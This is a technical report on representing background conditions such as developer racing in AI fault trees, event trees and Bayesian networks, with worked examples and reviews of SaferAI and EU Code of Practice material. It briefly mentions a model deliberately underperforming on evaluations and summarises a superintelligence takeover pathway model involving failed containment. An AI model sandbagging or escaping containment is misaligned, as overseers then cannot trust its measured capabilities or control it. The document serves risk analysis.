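# Encoding background conditions in AI fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks

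## Background conditions and the three kinds of risk model

A risk model is a structured description of how a harm could happen and how likely it is. Engineers have built such models for reactors, spacecraft and chemical plants for decades, and researchers are now building them for advanced AI. This report covers three kinds. A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome and works backward to the combinations of failures that would cause it. An event tree starts with an initial mishap and traces what could follow, depending on which safeguards work or fail. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable.

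Engineers developed fault trees and event trees for machinery, and these models consist mostly of events: a valve sticks, a pump stops, an operator misreads a gauge. Some concerns about AI are not events. Developers may be racing one another to release the next system, or regulators may have no legal power to hold back a release. Both plausibly make injury more likely, since a developer in a hurry tests less and a reviewer without powers cannot insist on more testing. Racing and weak regulation are background conditions, which are standing states of the world that change how likely harmful events are without being harmful events themselves. A model that omits them has no place for much of what governments could change, but an analyst who includes them must decide where in the model to put them, and this choice affects the results.

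### Conditions and hazards

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a review written mainly at the research organisation SaferAI, defines a hazard as the source of a risk and a harm as the adverse outcome. A scenario is the ordered chain of events from hazard to harm. The review's checklist for a well-formed scenario has the analyst name the initiating hazard, put the intermediate events in causal order, mark where barriers may hold or fail, and state the final harm. Racing and weak regulation belong under a separate entry in the checklist, "contextual pre-conditions".

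Taken literally, "source of a risk" would cover racing between developers as well. A background condition differs from a proximate hazard in the role it plays in a particular accident. Suppose a developer releases a system with a dangerous defect, which its own testing missed and an outside reviewer failed to stop, and people are harmed. The defect is the proximate hazard because it leads directly to harm once the safeguards have failed. The accident would not have happened without the defect, or if testing had caught it. Without the race, the accident would have been less likely but could still have happened, because unhurried developers miss defects too.

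Background conditions have two other features that matter to a modeller. The conditions last, so a race may be under way for years before any particular system exists. They also tend to affect several events at once. The competition that shortens a developer's testing may also give the outside reviewer less time and access, and make a government reluctant to delay a national champion.

Whether something counts as a condition or an event depends on the question. In a study of why developers race, racing would be the outcome, and the background conditions would be things like the state of the capital market or of relations between governments. Some cases are awkward even when the question is settled. Poor security at a data centre is a standing state, but an analyst could equally well record the event that an intruder gets in, and give that event a higher probability because security is poor.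 An analyst can treat any condition this way, but the model then has no separate variable for the condition, so nobody can later vary it.

### Fault trees

Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in 1962, under a US Air Force contract, to study the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) report in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that three trees gave a complete overview of the Minuteman system, one each for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor and a faulty launch. The handbook is NASA's revision of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1981 manual. NASA was slow to adopt the method. An early calculation for the Apollo programme gave such a low chance of success that the agency largely abandoned quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

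To build a fault tree, the analyst starts with the top event, which is the unwanted outcome, and places its immediate causes below it, joined by a gate. The output of an AND gate is true only if all its inputs are true, while an OR gate needs at least one true input. The analyst breaks down each cause in the same way, stopping at basic events, and assigns probabilities to those. Each event in the tree either occurs or does not. A hospital's electricity supply will serve as an example.

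> Hospital loses power = mains fail AND (generator does not start OR fuel tank is empty)
>
> Minimal cut sets: {mains fail, generator does not start} and {mains fail, fuel tank is empty}

A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. The full list of minimal cut sets covers every way the tree's basic events can cause the top event. Analysts can use this list before they have any probabilities. For example, they can look for cut sets with only one member, each of which is a single failure that can cause the whole system to fail.

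Analysts usually estimate the probability of the top event by adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its members. The sum is an approximation, since the exact rule for two events is P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), and adding leaves out the last term. Stamatelatos and colleagues note that most failure probabilities are below 0.1, which keeps approximations of this kind accurate. For two independent events with probability 0.01 each, the missing term is 0.0001. Background conditions are usually more probable than that. Two events with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 would add up to 1.1, but a probability can't exceed 1. An analyst who includes racing in a fault tree therefore has to check that the sum is still accurate, as well as checking the tree's logic.

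The logic is a harder problem because a gate's inputs fully determine its output, so the tree can't show that a condition only makes an event more likely. If the analyst treats racing as another basic event, the tree will imply something that hardly anyone believes. Racing becomes necessary if it goes under an AND gate with the defect and the failed safeguards, which implies that no accident can happen without a race. An OR gate at the top of the tree would instead make racing sufficient, so that a race alone causes the harm.

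A fault tree contains the faults and treats the environment as the setting of the analysis. Stamatelatos and colleagues define the method as examining a system "in the context of its environment and operation" to find the realistic ways in which the top event can occur. Engineers could often accept this division because a machine's surroundings are part of its specification, as with a missile in a silo. But an AI developer's environment includes its competitors and the law, which can change within the life of a single product and which other people are trying to influence.

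### Event trees and the Reactor Safety Study

To build an event tree, the analyst picks an initiating event, such as a broken coolant pipe, and lists, in order, the safeguards that should respond. The tree splits at each safeguard, usually into two branches, for success and failure. Each path through the tree is a separate sequence of events with its own end state, which may range from a minor nuisance to a catastrophe. The UK Atomic Energy Authority's design offices used the method in 1968, before the method had its present name, while working on a heavy water reactor.

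> Mains fail (0.02) → generator does not start (0.1) → battery runs out before the repair (0.3)
>
> Probability of this path: 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0006

These numbers are invented. The 0.1 is the conditional probability that the generator does not start given that the mains have failed, and the 0.3 is the conditional probability that the battery runs out given both earlier failures. Stamatelatos and colleagues state the general rule that the probability of each event in a sequence is conditional on the events before it. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the exact probability of the sequence. If an analyst instead takes each figure from a test of the component on its own, the product is correct only when the failures are independent.

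The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, gave the event tree its name and combined event trees with fault trees on a large scale. The team had found that fault trees for a whole plant grew too large to handle, so it used event trees to trace the possible accident sequences after an initiating event, and fault trees to supply the probability that each safety system in a sequence would fail. Touzet and colleagues describe the study as the first to apply a probabilistic approach systematically, integrating the two kinds of tree to model complex accident pathways and quantify their likelihood and consequences. Its influence grew after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, in which equipment failures and human errors compounded one another in a way that older methods were poorly suited to predicting.

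Probabilistic risk assessment, as this whole style of analysis is now called, still uses the same division of labour. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a full assessment of the Space Shuttle could contain tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

Event trees handle degree better than fault trees do, because the analyst can give the same safeguard a different probability of failure on different branches. However, an event tree starts with an initiating event, and background conditions exist before that event. In an AI example from Touzet and colleagues, the initiating event is the public release, without sufficient safeguards, of a model that can produce highly convincing phishing schemes. The later splits cover whether somebody adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure.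 A race between developers or weak regulation would matter mainly before the release, as a reason why the safeguards were insufficient, so the tree starts after these conditions have had much of their effect.

### Bayesian networks

The third form, the Bayesian network, came from computer science. Judea Pearl, who worked on reasoning under uncertainty in AI programs, formalised it in the 1980s. A network consists of nodes, which stand for variables, and arrows, which run from a variable to those that depend on it directly. The variable at the tail of an arrow is a parent of the variable at its head. The arrows may not form a loop. Each variable has a conditional probability table, with one row for every combination of its parents' states. The table has one row if the variable has no parents, two if it has one yes-or-no parent, and four if it has two such parents.

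> Storm → mains fail; storm → fuel delivery is late
>
> Table for "mains fail": 0.10 if there is a storm, 0.01 if there is none

The diagram and the tables together fix the probability of every possible state of affairs. To get it, the analyst multiplies one entry from each table:

P(storm, mains fail, delivery late) = P(storm) × P(mains fail | storm) × P(delivery late | storm)

The vertical bar means "given". The numbers in the table, again invented, illustrate how a network differs from a fault tree. The table records that a storm raises the probability of a power cut from 0.01 to 0.10, although a storm neither guarantees a power cut nor is necessary for one.

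Touzet and colleagues see advantages in Bayesian networks, including that they combine expert judgement with data and make a risk model's assumptions explicit, so others can audit them. Their small example links misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend), insufficient testing and adversarial attacks to harmful outcomes. They also have a serious reservation, which is that the arrows are themselves a strong assumption about what depends on what and are difficult to validate in full. A missing arrow implies that two things have no direct connection, and readers easily overlook this assumption because nothing in the diagram marks it.

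### Adapting the techniques to AI

Touzet and colleagues find that work on AI risk has tended either to describe detailed scenarios without assigning probabilities or to measure a model's capabilities on benchmarks without estimating harm. A capability score is at most one input to such an estimate. They recommend combining the two approaches by laying out the pathways with a fault tree or event tree, then quantifying them with a method that accounts for dependence, such as a Bayesian network. Where there are too many pathways to quantify, minimal cut sets can help analysts choose which to examine first. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that the general-purpose nature of AI makes it hard to list every scenario, and that historical data on AI failures are scarce.

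This is a sensible general programme, but it doesn't settle how to handle background conditions. The checklist for scenarios includes contextual pre-conditions, but the review's short descriptions of the trees mention only logic gates for fault trees and the success or failure of safety functions for event trees. This omission can lead to errors, as in the review's example fault tree, whose top event is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign that destabilises an election. The suggested branches are that AI generates convincing fake media AND human oversight fails to detect it, OR AI-driven targeting delivers the material to persuadable voters, OR a platform's recommendation algorithms amplify it. If AND binds more tightly than OR, as is usual in logic, amplification is enough to destabilise an election even with no fake media, which is surely not the intended meaning. Amplification by recommendation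 algorithms is a fairly permanent feature of a platform that makes a campaign more likely to succeed. It is closer to a background condition than to a fault, so it should not be an input to an OR gate.

The review reports a formula from Wisakanto and colleagues that raises a similar difficulty. They estimate the probability of a harmful scenario by multiplying the probability that a capability exists, the probability that somebody misuses it given that it exists, and the probability that harm occurs given the misuse. This is a single path through an event tree. It has no separate factor for racing, which could affect all three probabilities. An assessor who believes that it does must adjust each of them by judgement, probably without recording how much of the adjustment was due to racing. Fault trees for AI have included conditions from the start. Barrett and Baum, whose 2017 model the review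 cites, used them to find combinations of "events and conditions" that could end in a catastrophe from superintelligent AI. They did not quantify their tree, so they did not have to decide what probability to give a condition or how it should affect the events around it.

### The European requirement

The question matters in practice because developers in the European market now face a demand for such models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission released the Code on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, which the chairs who led the drafting estimated to be about 5 to 15 companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*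 (2025), the underlying legal obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later.

Measure 3.3 of the chapter commits signatories to modelling each systemic risk they have identified. They must build on the risk scenarios they developed earlier, take account of the information they have gathered, and use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. It names no method, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the Code leaves "state of the art" methods undefined. Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks are all eligible. Numbers are optional because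 Measure 3.4 allows qualitative as well as quantitative estimates of risk.

The chapter gives partial guidance on background conditions. An appendix lists potential sources of systemic risk, which include not only a model's properties but also its context, such as the balance between attackers and defenders, weak infrastructure security, and the vulnerability of the environment that the model may affect. The list does not mention weak regulation or racing between developers, although it is expressly non-exhaustive. Providers could still bring evidence about racing into their analysis through Measure 3.1, under which signatories gather information that is not tied to their own model, for example through market analyses and forecasts of general trends. The chapter lets them decide how to use this evidence in a risk model.

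Two other provisions make the choice more important. A signatory must tell the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under which reasonably foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. These conditions could include an intensified race or the repeal of a rule on which the safety argument relied. If one of them occurs, the signatory has grounds to update its report. A provider whose risk model includes racing as a separate item can then calculate how much racing changes its estimate, whereas a provider that included racing only implicitly in the other probabilities has to estimate them all again. Signatories that rely on a particular state-of-the-art method to show that they have followed the chapter must also record why they chose it and give the AI Office that record on request.

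### A running example

A small example lets us compare the ways of putting a condition into a model. All its numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and they describe no real developer.

A developer is about to release an AI system. Harm follows only if the system has a dangerous defect (D), the developer's own testing misses it (M), and an outside review then fails to stop the release (F). The defect is the proximate hazard, and testing and review are safeguards, meaning measures that must fail before harm can follow.

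The background condition is racing (R), which has a probability of 0.5. Unlike the failure rate of a valve, this probability expresses the analyst's uncertainty about whether the developer is in a race at the time of the release. Real competition comes in degrees, but the example treats it as present or absent so that all three kinds of model can represent it in the same way.

| | Probability under racing | Probability without racing |
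|---|---|---|
| D: the system has a dangerous defect | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| M: testing misses the defect | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| F: outside review fails to stop the release | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The probabilities for M apply to a system that has the defect, and those for F apply to a defective system that has already passed the developer's tests. Racing makes both failures more likely because the developer cuts testing short and the reviewers get less time and access. The assumption that racing has no effect on D is open to dispute, since hurried engineers may well build more defects into a system, but it confines the influence of racing to the two safeguards. The last assumption is that, once we know whether there is a race, a failure of testing does not change the probability that review fails.

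An analyst can bring R into a model with these inputs in four ways: a house event or an inhibit gate in a fault tree, a conditioning branch in an event tree, or a parent node in a Bayesian network.

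## House events: fixing the condition before calculating

A house event, drawn as a small house, is a fault-tree input that the analyst sets to true or false before calculating. Stamatelatos and colleagues use it for an event that is "normally expected to occur", such as a system's move from one phase of operation to the next, and add that such events are not faults in themselves. Racing is likewise not a fault in any developer's system, but it fits "normally expected to occur" less well, because people often disagree about whether there is a race. DOE (2004), a handbook from the US Department of Energy, defines house events more broadly, to include any condition the analyst assumes to exist as a boundary condition of the tree. Racing and weak regulation can be house events under this definition.

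Analysts turn a house event on or off instead of estimating its probability. According to PTC's *House Event*, a help page for fault tree software, the event has a probability of 1 when on and 0 when off. Analysts use these events to enable or disable branches of a tree and to specify which conditions hold in a particular scenario.

### How the setting changes the tree

Russell, Atwood and colleagues (1993) give the exact rules for house events in the *SAPHIRE Technical Reference Manual*. SAPHIRE is a suite of programs that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed for risk assessment. Before solving a tree, it simplifies every gate that has a house event as an input.

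| | House event is true | House event is false |
|---|---|---|
| AND gate | The program removes the input | The whole gate becomes false |
| OR gate | The whole gate becomes true | The program removes the input |

An input fixed as true has no effect on an AND gate, while one fixed as false makes the gate false. For an OR gate, a false input has no effect and a true one makes the gate true. A gate fixed in this way acts as a house event for the gate above it, so a single setting can remove a large branch.

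The program also has a third setting, "ignore", which removes the event from the tree. Under an AND gate this has the same effect as setting the event to true, and under an OR gate the same effect as setting it to false. An analyst who deletes racing from a tree because people disagree about it is therefore still assuming that there is a race, if the event was under an AND gate, or that there is none, if it was under an OR gate.

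### Two runs of the running example

A house event cannot change the probability of another event. In the running example, the simplest approach is therefore to keep two sets of probabilities for the failures of testing (M) and review (F), and to multiply the probability of a defect (D) by the set that matches the setting of R.

> Racing on: 0.10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.030
>
> Racing off: 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002

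The main advantage of a house event is that neither run needs a probability of racing. That probability is hard to estimate because there have been few races to build advanced AI, and people disagree about what would count as one. The analyst can leave it unspecified and still calculate how much racing changes the probability of harm. In this case, harm is 15 times as likely with racing on.

The runs are also easy to audit because each contains a definite assumption and a short calculation, which a reader can check without judging how likely the assumption is. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe a fault tree as a snapshot of a system in a given configuration, and recommend always showing on the tree the assumed states of anything at the system's boundary. This is partly for documentation and partly so that somebody can later replace an assumed state with its own model. For example, an analysis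 of why developers race could replace a house event for racing.

People who disagree about the condition can compare results under each other's assumptions. Suppose a regulator believes that developers are racing and the developer denies it. They may accept both calculated probabilities of harm, 0.002 and 0.030, and disagree only about which one applies. They need to settle whether there is a race only if the highest acceptable probability lies between those two figures. If the limit is 0.05, both results are acceptable, and if it is 0.001, neither is.

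### One tree for both states

The drawback of swapping figures by hand is that the tree doesn't include the effect of racing. An analyst who changes the figure for testing but forgets the one for review gets a result that fits neither the racing state nor the non-racing state. It is safer to build the effect into the tree as an additional failure mode that only racing enables.

Testing has a 0.2 probability of missing the defect in the ordinary way, whether or not there is a race. During a race, there is also a 0.5 probability of a rushed miss, for example because the developer skips the test that would have found the defect.

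> M = ordinary miss (0.2) OR [R AND rushed miss (0.5)]

When R is false, the AND gate is false, the OR gate loses that input, and the probability of M is 0.2. When R is true, the rushed miss can also occur, and testing catches the defect only when neither kind of miss occurs. If the two kinds are independent, the probability of M is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6, as the example requires.

The rushed miss has a probability of 0.5 rather than 0.4 (0.6 − 0.2) because some defects that a rushed test misses would have escaped an ordinary test too. If p₀ is the probability of failure without the condition and p₁ the probability with it, the additional failure mode has probability (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀). For outside review, this is (0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.444.

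> F = ordinary failure (0.1) OR [R AND rushed failure (0.444)]
>
> Harm = D AND M AND F

The tree has four minimal cut sets with racing on. With racing off it has one, which consists of the defect, the ordinary miss and the ordinary failure of review.

| Minimal cut set with racing on | Probability |
|---|---|
| Defect, ordinary miss, ordinary failure | 0.0020 |
| Defect, ordinary miss, rushed failure | 0.0089 |
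| Defect, rushed miss, ordinary failure | 0.0050 |
| Defect, rushed miss, rushed failure | 0.0222 |

The list shows where the additional risk comes from, since the most probable cut set by far is the one in which the race defeats both safeguards. However, the four probabilities add up to 0.038, which is 27 per cent too high. The sum counts cases in which a safeguard fails in both ways at once more than once, and these failures are too probable for that error to be negligible. The analyst can avoid it by calculating M and F first and then multiplying them, which gives exactly 0.030 because each basic event appears only once in the tree after R is set.

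The method works best when the additional failure mode is something that could happen, like a skipped test. If nobody can describe the rushed miss, the 0.5 is only a number chosen to give the right total, and an auditor cannot check it against what happens in practice.

### Conditions that help as well as harm

With only AND and OR gates, turning a house event on can never make the top event less likely. But some background conditions make some failures more likely and others less likely. Suppose hurried testers skip the slow checks, while testers with no rival become careless about the routine ones. Racing then makes skipped slow checks more likely and careless routine checks less likely. The tree needs a NOT gate, which turns true into false and false into true, to represent both effects.

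> M = [R AND slow check needed] OR [NOT R AND routine check needed]

Here "slow check needed" means that testers who skip the slow checks would miss the defect, and "routine check needed" means that careless testers would miss it. Once the analyst sets R, the NOT causes no difficulty, because one branch disappears and the other is an ordinary tree with ordinary minimal cut sets.

A single list of cut sets for both states is harder to produce. In an ordinary tree, a cut set is enough to cause the top event whatever else happens, because no further event can undo the failure. A NOT gate allows a further event to prevent the failure, as the start of a race does when only a routine check would find the defect. The list therefore has to include the absence of conditions as well as their presence, as in {R, slow check needed} and {no R, routine check needed}. It also needs a third entry, {slow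 check needed, routine check needed}, because testing will miss such a defect whether there is a race or not. Reading combinations off the branches gives only the first two. Logicians call these smallest sufficient combinations prime implicants.

In the program that Russell and colleagues describe, the user marks a gate as negated, and the program switches the gate between AND and OR and negates its inputs. If an analyst defines racing as "two developers are close to the same capability AND neither has agreed to wait", its negation becomes "they are not close OR at least one has agreed to wait". When a tree uses a gate in both its plain and negated forms, the program makes a second copy of the gate, which can at most double the number of gates.

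### The cost of leaving the condition open

Each run with a house event gives a conditional probability, so the 0.030 is the probability of harm given a race, not the overall probability of harm. To get the overall probability, the analyst has to weight the two runs by how likely a race is. With the example's probability of 0.5 for racing, the result is 0.5 × 0.030 + 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.016, but this requires the estimate that the house event was meant to avoid. Reporting the midpoint of the two runs also assumes a probability of 0.5. The difference between the runs, 0.028, compares two assumed states and need not equal the effect of a policy that ends a race.

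With k conditions that can each be on or off, the analyst needs up to 2ᵏ runs to cover every combination. That is 4 runs for racing and weak regulation, 32 for five conditions and 1,024 for ten. A computer can do this easily, but a thousand separate results are too many to base a decision on, so in practice the analyst will publish a few. If the analyst chooses the combinations that seem plausible, they are still judging probabilities, but without giving numbers that others could dispute.

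### Fixed scenarios in current AI risk models

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do not use house events, but they too calculate under fixed assumptions. Their method, which also comes from SaferAI, has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage of the attack, and the damage if it succeeds.
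3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose evidence about AI capabilities that bears on each quantity, at present mostly benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if the attackers had an AI model able to solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, drawing repeatedly from the experts' ranges to get a distribution for the year's harm.

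The AI model is the closest thing to a house event in this method. Experts estimate most of the quantities without it and then for about five levels of capability, while the attacker and the target stay the same. The difference between those estimates is the effect of AI within the scenario. Comparing scenarios is harder because each is modeled separately, and the stages may differ as well as the numbers.

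The method has the same problem of too many combinations. Murray and colleagues use published lists of attackers, targets and methods, which would combine into 560 cyberattack scenarios. They remove the implausible ones and select from the rest, mainly by historical frequency and by how much AI could help the attacker. They acknowledge that this favours familiar kinds of attack. They also acknowledge that the method does not estimate total risk, because experts could make credible estimates only for detailed scenarios, which limited how many could be covered.

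Murray and colleagues state several of the conditions they hold fixed. Their estimates depend on the type of attacker and target, on the success of earlier stages, and on the benchmark tasks the AI model can solve. They also assume that evaluations measure a model's capabilities accurately. If testers fail to draw out what a model can do, or the model deliberately underperforms, every scenario will understate the risk. They do not list racing between developers or the strength of regulation among these conditions.

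The strength of the target's defences is a less clear case, because the paper never says it is fixed. Experts consider which existing defences AI would help an attacker to overcome, and the instructions for AI-generated estimates call for an average over attempts against targets with varying defences. Murray and colleagues vary the defences deliberately only when testing whether these estimates respond sensibly. In a ransomware example, they put the chance that an attacker runs malicious code on a small firm's computers at 50 per cent, with a range from 20 to 90, based partly on how many companies have particular security tools. If more firms bought better tools, an expert would have to revise the 50 per cent by judgement, because the model has no separate setting for defences.

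Still, explicit scenarios make individual estimates easier to challenge. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons for them, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three, and each time his comments were closer to the original estimate than to the false one. For the stage at which the malicious code runs, they had raised the estimate from 50 to 85 per cent, and he suggested 60. This is modest evidence, because there was only one reviewer and he knew that some values might be false. It also shows only that a reviewer can catch a wrong number within a scenario, since he was not asked whether the scenario had left out an important condition.

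## Inhibit gates: making the condition a requirement for harm

An inhibit gate keeps the condition in the fault tree and gives it a probability, so one calculation produces the overall figure and the analyst doesn't have to weight separate runs afterwards. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) defines it as a gate with a single input, which produces the output only if a qualifying condition holds. The handbook draws the gate as a hexagon, with the input below it and the condition, called the conditioning event, in an ellipse to its right.

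Their first example is a chemical reaction that goes to completion only in the presence of a catalyst. The input is that all the reagents are present, and the conditioning event is that the catalyst, which takes no part in the reaction, is present too. The second example is a petrol line that freezes only below a critical temperature. In the NASA revision, Stamatelatos and colleagues replaced the petrol line with an O-ring, a seal that stops being pliable in the cold. The temperature example works less well because the condition already implies the input. The input is that the temperature is low, and the condition is that it is below the critical value, so the gate splits one cause in two.

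Racing resembles the catalyst in some ways, since it does no harm by itself and may persist after the accident. An inhibit gate suits racing only if the accident requires a race, as the reaction requires its catalyst.

### An AND gate in another shape

An inhibit gate works as an AND gate in calculations. PTC's *Inhibit Gate* gives a truth table for a gate with two inputs and a condition, and the output is true only when all three are true. According to ReliaSoft's *Inhibit Gates*, a help page for another fault tree program, the gate adds no real modelling capability. An analyst could replace it with an AND gate that has one more input and get the same results.

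The reason to draw the condition separately is to show which items are failures and which are circumstances. Vesely and colleagues treat the inputs to an AND gate as jointly causing the output, whereas the output of an inhibit gate has one cause, which operates under a condition. In the running example, the defect and the two failed safeguards would be below the gate and the race would be at its side. A reader could see at once that the developer's engineers can work on the defect and the safeguards but not on the race. ReliaSoft likewise describes the conditional event as typically external to the configuration that the tree represents.

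PTC's *Conditional Event* says that the main purpose of showing a condition separately is visual emphasis, and that the condition is generally either very rare or very common. Its example is a fire, which needs fuel and heat in the presence of oxygen. Oxygen is so common that people forget to list it, and a tree without it would predict most fires just as well. But anyone designing a fire suppression system needs to see it, because removing oxygen is one way to put out a fire. Weak regulation could be similar. If no country can hold back a release, an analyst may stop noticing that weak regulation is a condition.

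However, the distinction is only visual. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) translates fault trees into causal models, using Halpern and Pearl's formal account of when one event is an actual cause of another. It shows that every event in a minimal cut set is a cause. An inhibit gate computes as an AND gate, so its conditioning event belongs to the minimal cut sets that pass through it. By this standard, a race drawn at the side of the gate is as much a cause of the harm as the defect drawn below it.

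Vesely and colleagues class the conditioning event as a primary event, meaning one that the analyst does not develop further. To model why developers race, an analyst can instead put the race under an ordinary AND gate and build a branch below it, but the diagram then no longer visually marks the race as a condition.

### Necessary and contributing conditions

A modeller who uses an inhibit gate makes the strong claim that harm by this path is impossible without the condition. If the gate is at the top of the tree, every minimal cut set includes racing. The running example has only one minimal cut set, {racing, defect, testing misses it, review fails}.

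Stamatelatos and colleagues define a minimal path set as a smallest set of events whose non-occurrence guarantees that the top event will not occur. If racing is the condition on the top gate, "no race" is a path set by itself, so the tree implies that ending the race would make the system safe, however defective it is and however poorly it was tested. But racing is only a contributing condition, which makes accidents more likely without being necessary for them.

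Some background conditions are necessary, often because of how the analyst has defined the path. For example, if the path is "lawful release without outside review", the absence of a law requiring such review is a proper conditioning event, because the release would otherwise be unlawful. The developer might still release the system unlawfully, but that path belongs on a different branch. To test whether a condition is necessary, the analyst can suppose that it is absent and try to describe the same accident. If the description makes sense, the condition isn't necessary and the gate is in the wrong place.

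Moving the gate lower can solve the problem. The tree with a house event separated rushed misses from ordinary ones, and racing is necessary for the rushed ones. Both handbooks describe a second type of inhibit gate that suits this case. Its input is a condition that is necessary but not always sufficient for the output, and the ellipse gives the proportion of cases in which the condition leads to the output.

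> Rushed miss = racing, with the output following in 0.5 of cases

According to Vesely and colleagues, analysts use this type of gate mainly for secondary failures, in which a component fails under conditions it wasn't designed for. A test programme that needs three months and gets three weeks fails similarly. The ordinary miss keeps its own branch, so the tree no longer implies that harm requires a race. With a similar gate for outside review, the tree gives the correct overall probability of 0.016, provided that the analyst treats the race as one event where it appears under both safeguards.

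### The gate in the running example

Suppose the analyst nevertheless puts a single inhibit gate at the top, with racing as the conditioning event. The result depends on which probabilities the analyst uses for the failures of testing (M) and review (F). If the analyst estimates both assuming a race, they are 0.6 and 0.5.

> Racing (0.5) × defect (0.10) × M (0.6) × F (0.5) = 0.015

This is the correct probability that there is a race and harm follows. It omits the cases in which harm follows without a race, which have a probability of 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001. The error is small here, about 6 per cent of the total, but only because a race is as likely as not, and it grows quickly as the condition becomes rarer.

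| Probability of racing | Result with the gate | Correct total | Share of the total omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.0272 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.0048 | 38% |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.0023 | 87% |

The gate is therefore a fair approximation when the condition is common and makes harm much more likely. It is a poor one when the condition is rare, unless the condition is truly necessary, as a catalyst is. In that case harm never occurs without the condition, so the gate omits no cases, which is why PTC mentions rare conditions as a typical use.

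Even where an inhibit gate gives nearly the right total probability, it understates the risk that remains without the condition. Stamatelatos and colleagues describe an importance measure that gives the decrease in the top event's probability if a given event could not occur. Setting the probability of racing to zero reduces the top event's probability from 0.015 to 0 in the gated tree, but from 0.016 to 0.002 in the correct calculation. A regulator who will accept a probability of at most 0.001 would conclude from the gated tree that the absence of a race is sufficient, although the probability of harm would still be twice that limit.

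An analyst who uses average values for the safeguards makes a worse error. Averaged over racing and non-racing releases, testing misses the defect with probability 0.4 and review fails with probability 0.3.

> 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.006

This is well under half of the correct total. The averages already account for the chance that there is no race, and the gate then reduces the result again for the same reason. The mistake is easy to make because an analyst would get averages from a record of past releases that doesn't say which ones took place during a race.

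The handbooks have a rule that prevents it. When one input to an AND gate affects another, Vesely and colleagues require the analyst to write the dependency into the event's definition, as in "input B given the occurrence of A". Here, the label under the gate should read "testing misses the defect, given a race". With more than two inputs, each definition has to include all the events before it, so the label for review should mention the race, the defect and the failure of testing. If the label were only "testing fails", somebody could enter 0.4 without noticing that it is the wrong figure.

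### Six requirements for a superintelligence catastrophe

An early fault tree for advanced AI contains both necessary and contributing conditions, and treats them differently. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, call their model ASI-PATH. It covers scenarios in which humans build a "seed" AI that can improve itself. The seed AI then takes off, meaning that it produces a succession of more intelligent AIs. The outcome is an artificial superintelligence that gains enough power to dominate the world and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. The third layer of the tree has six conditions, joined by AND gates:

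1. Superintelligence from AI takeoff is possible.
2. Humans create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

The first is fully a background condition, since it is a fact about what is physically possible and within human ability, and would harm nobody by itself. Barrett and Baum drew it as an ordinary input, but they could have made it the conditioning event of an inhibit gate without changing the logic. Treating it as necessary for harm is safe here because the model excludes catastrophes from other kinds of AI, and takeoff cannot cause a catastrophe if it is impossible.

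*Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017), a companion chapter by the same authors, draws a similar condition in two ways. Its fault tree includes the physical possibility of building a superintelligence as one of the requirements under an AND gate. It also has a small event tree with two branches, one where superintelligence is possible, with probability p, and one where it is not, with probability 1 − p. The two drawings give the same answer for this condition, because nothing on the second branch can end in a superintelligence catastrophe. For racing, they would differ by the 0.001 that the inhibit gate omits.

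### Influences outside the gates

ASI-PATH also includes measures that could reduce the risk, such as review boards for risky research and efforts to encourage safety research. A lack of review boards is similar to weak regulation, and a catastrophe doesn't require it. Barrett and Baum point out that a board could misjudge a project, have no authority over research in other countries, or never learn of a secret project. A gate that required the absence of a board would exclude all these cases.

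They therefore put these measures outside the gates, using the conventions of influence diagrams. These are Bayesian networks that also have decision nodes, which are variables whose values somebody chooses. An arrow from a decision node enters the fault tree from the side and points to an event, showing that the decision influences the event without being necessary or sufficient for it.

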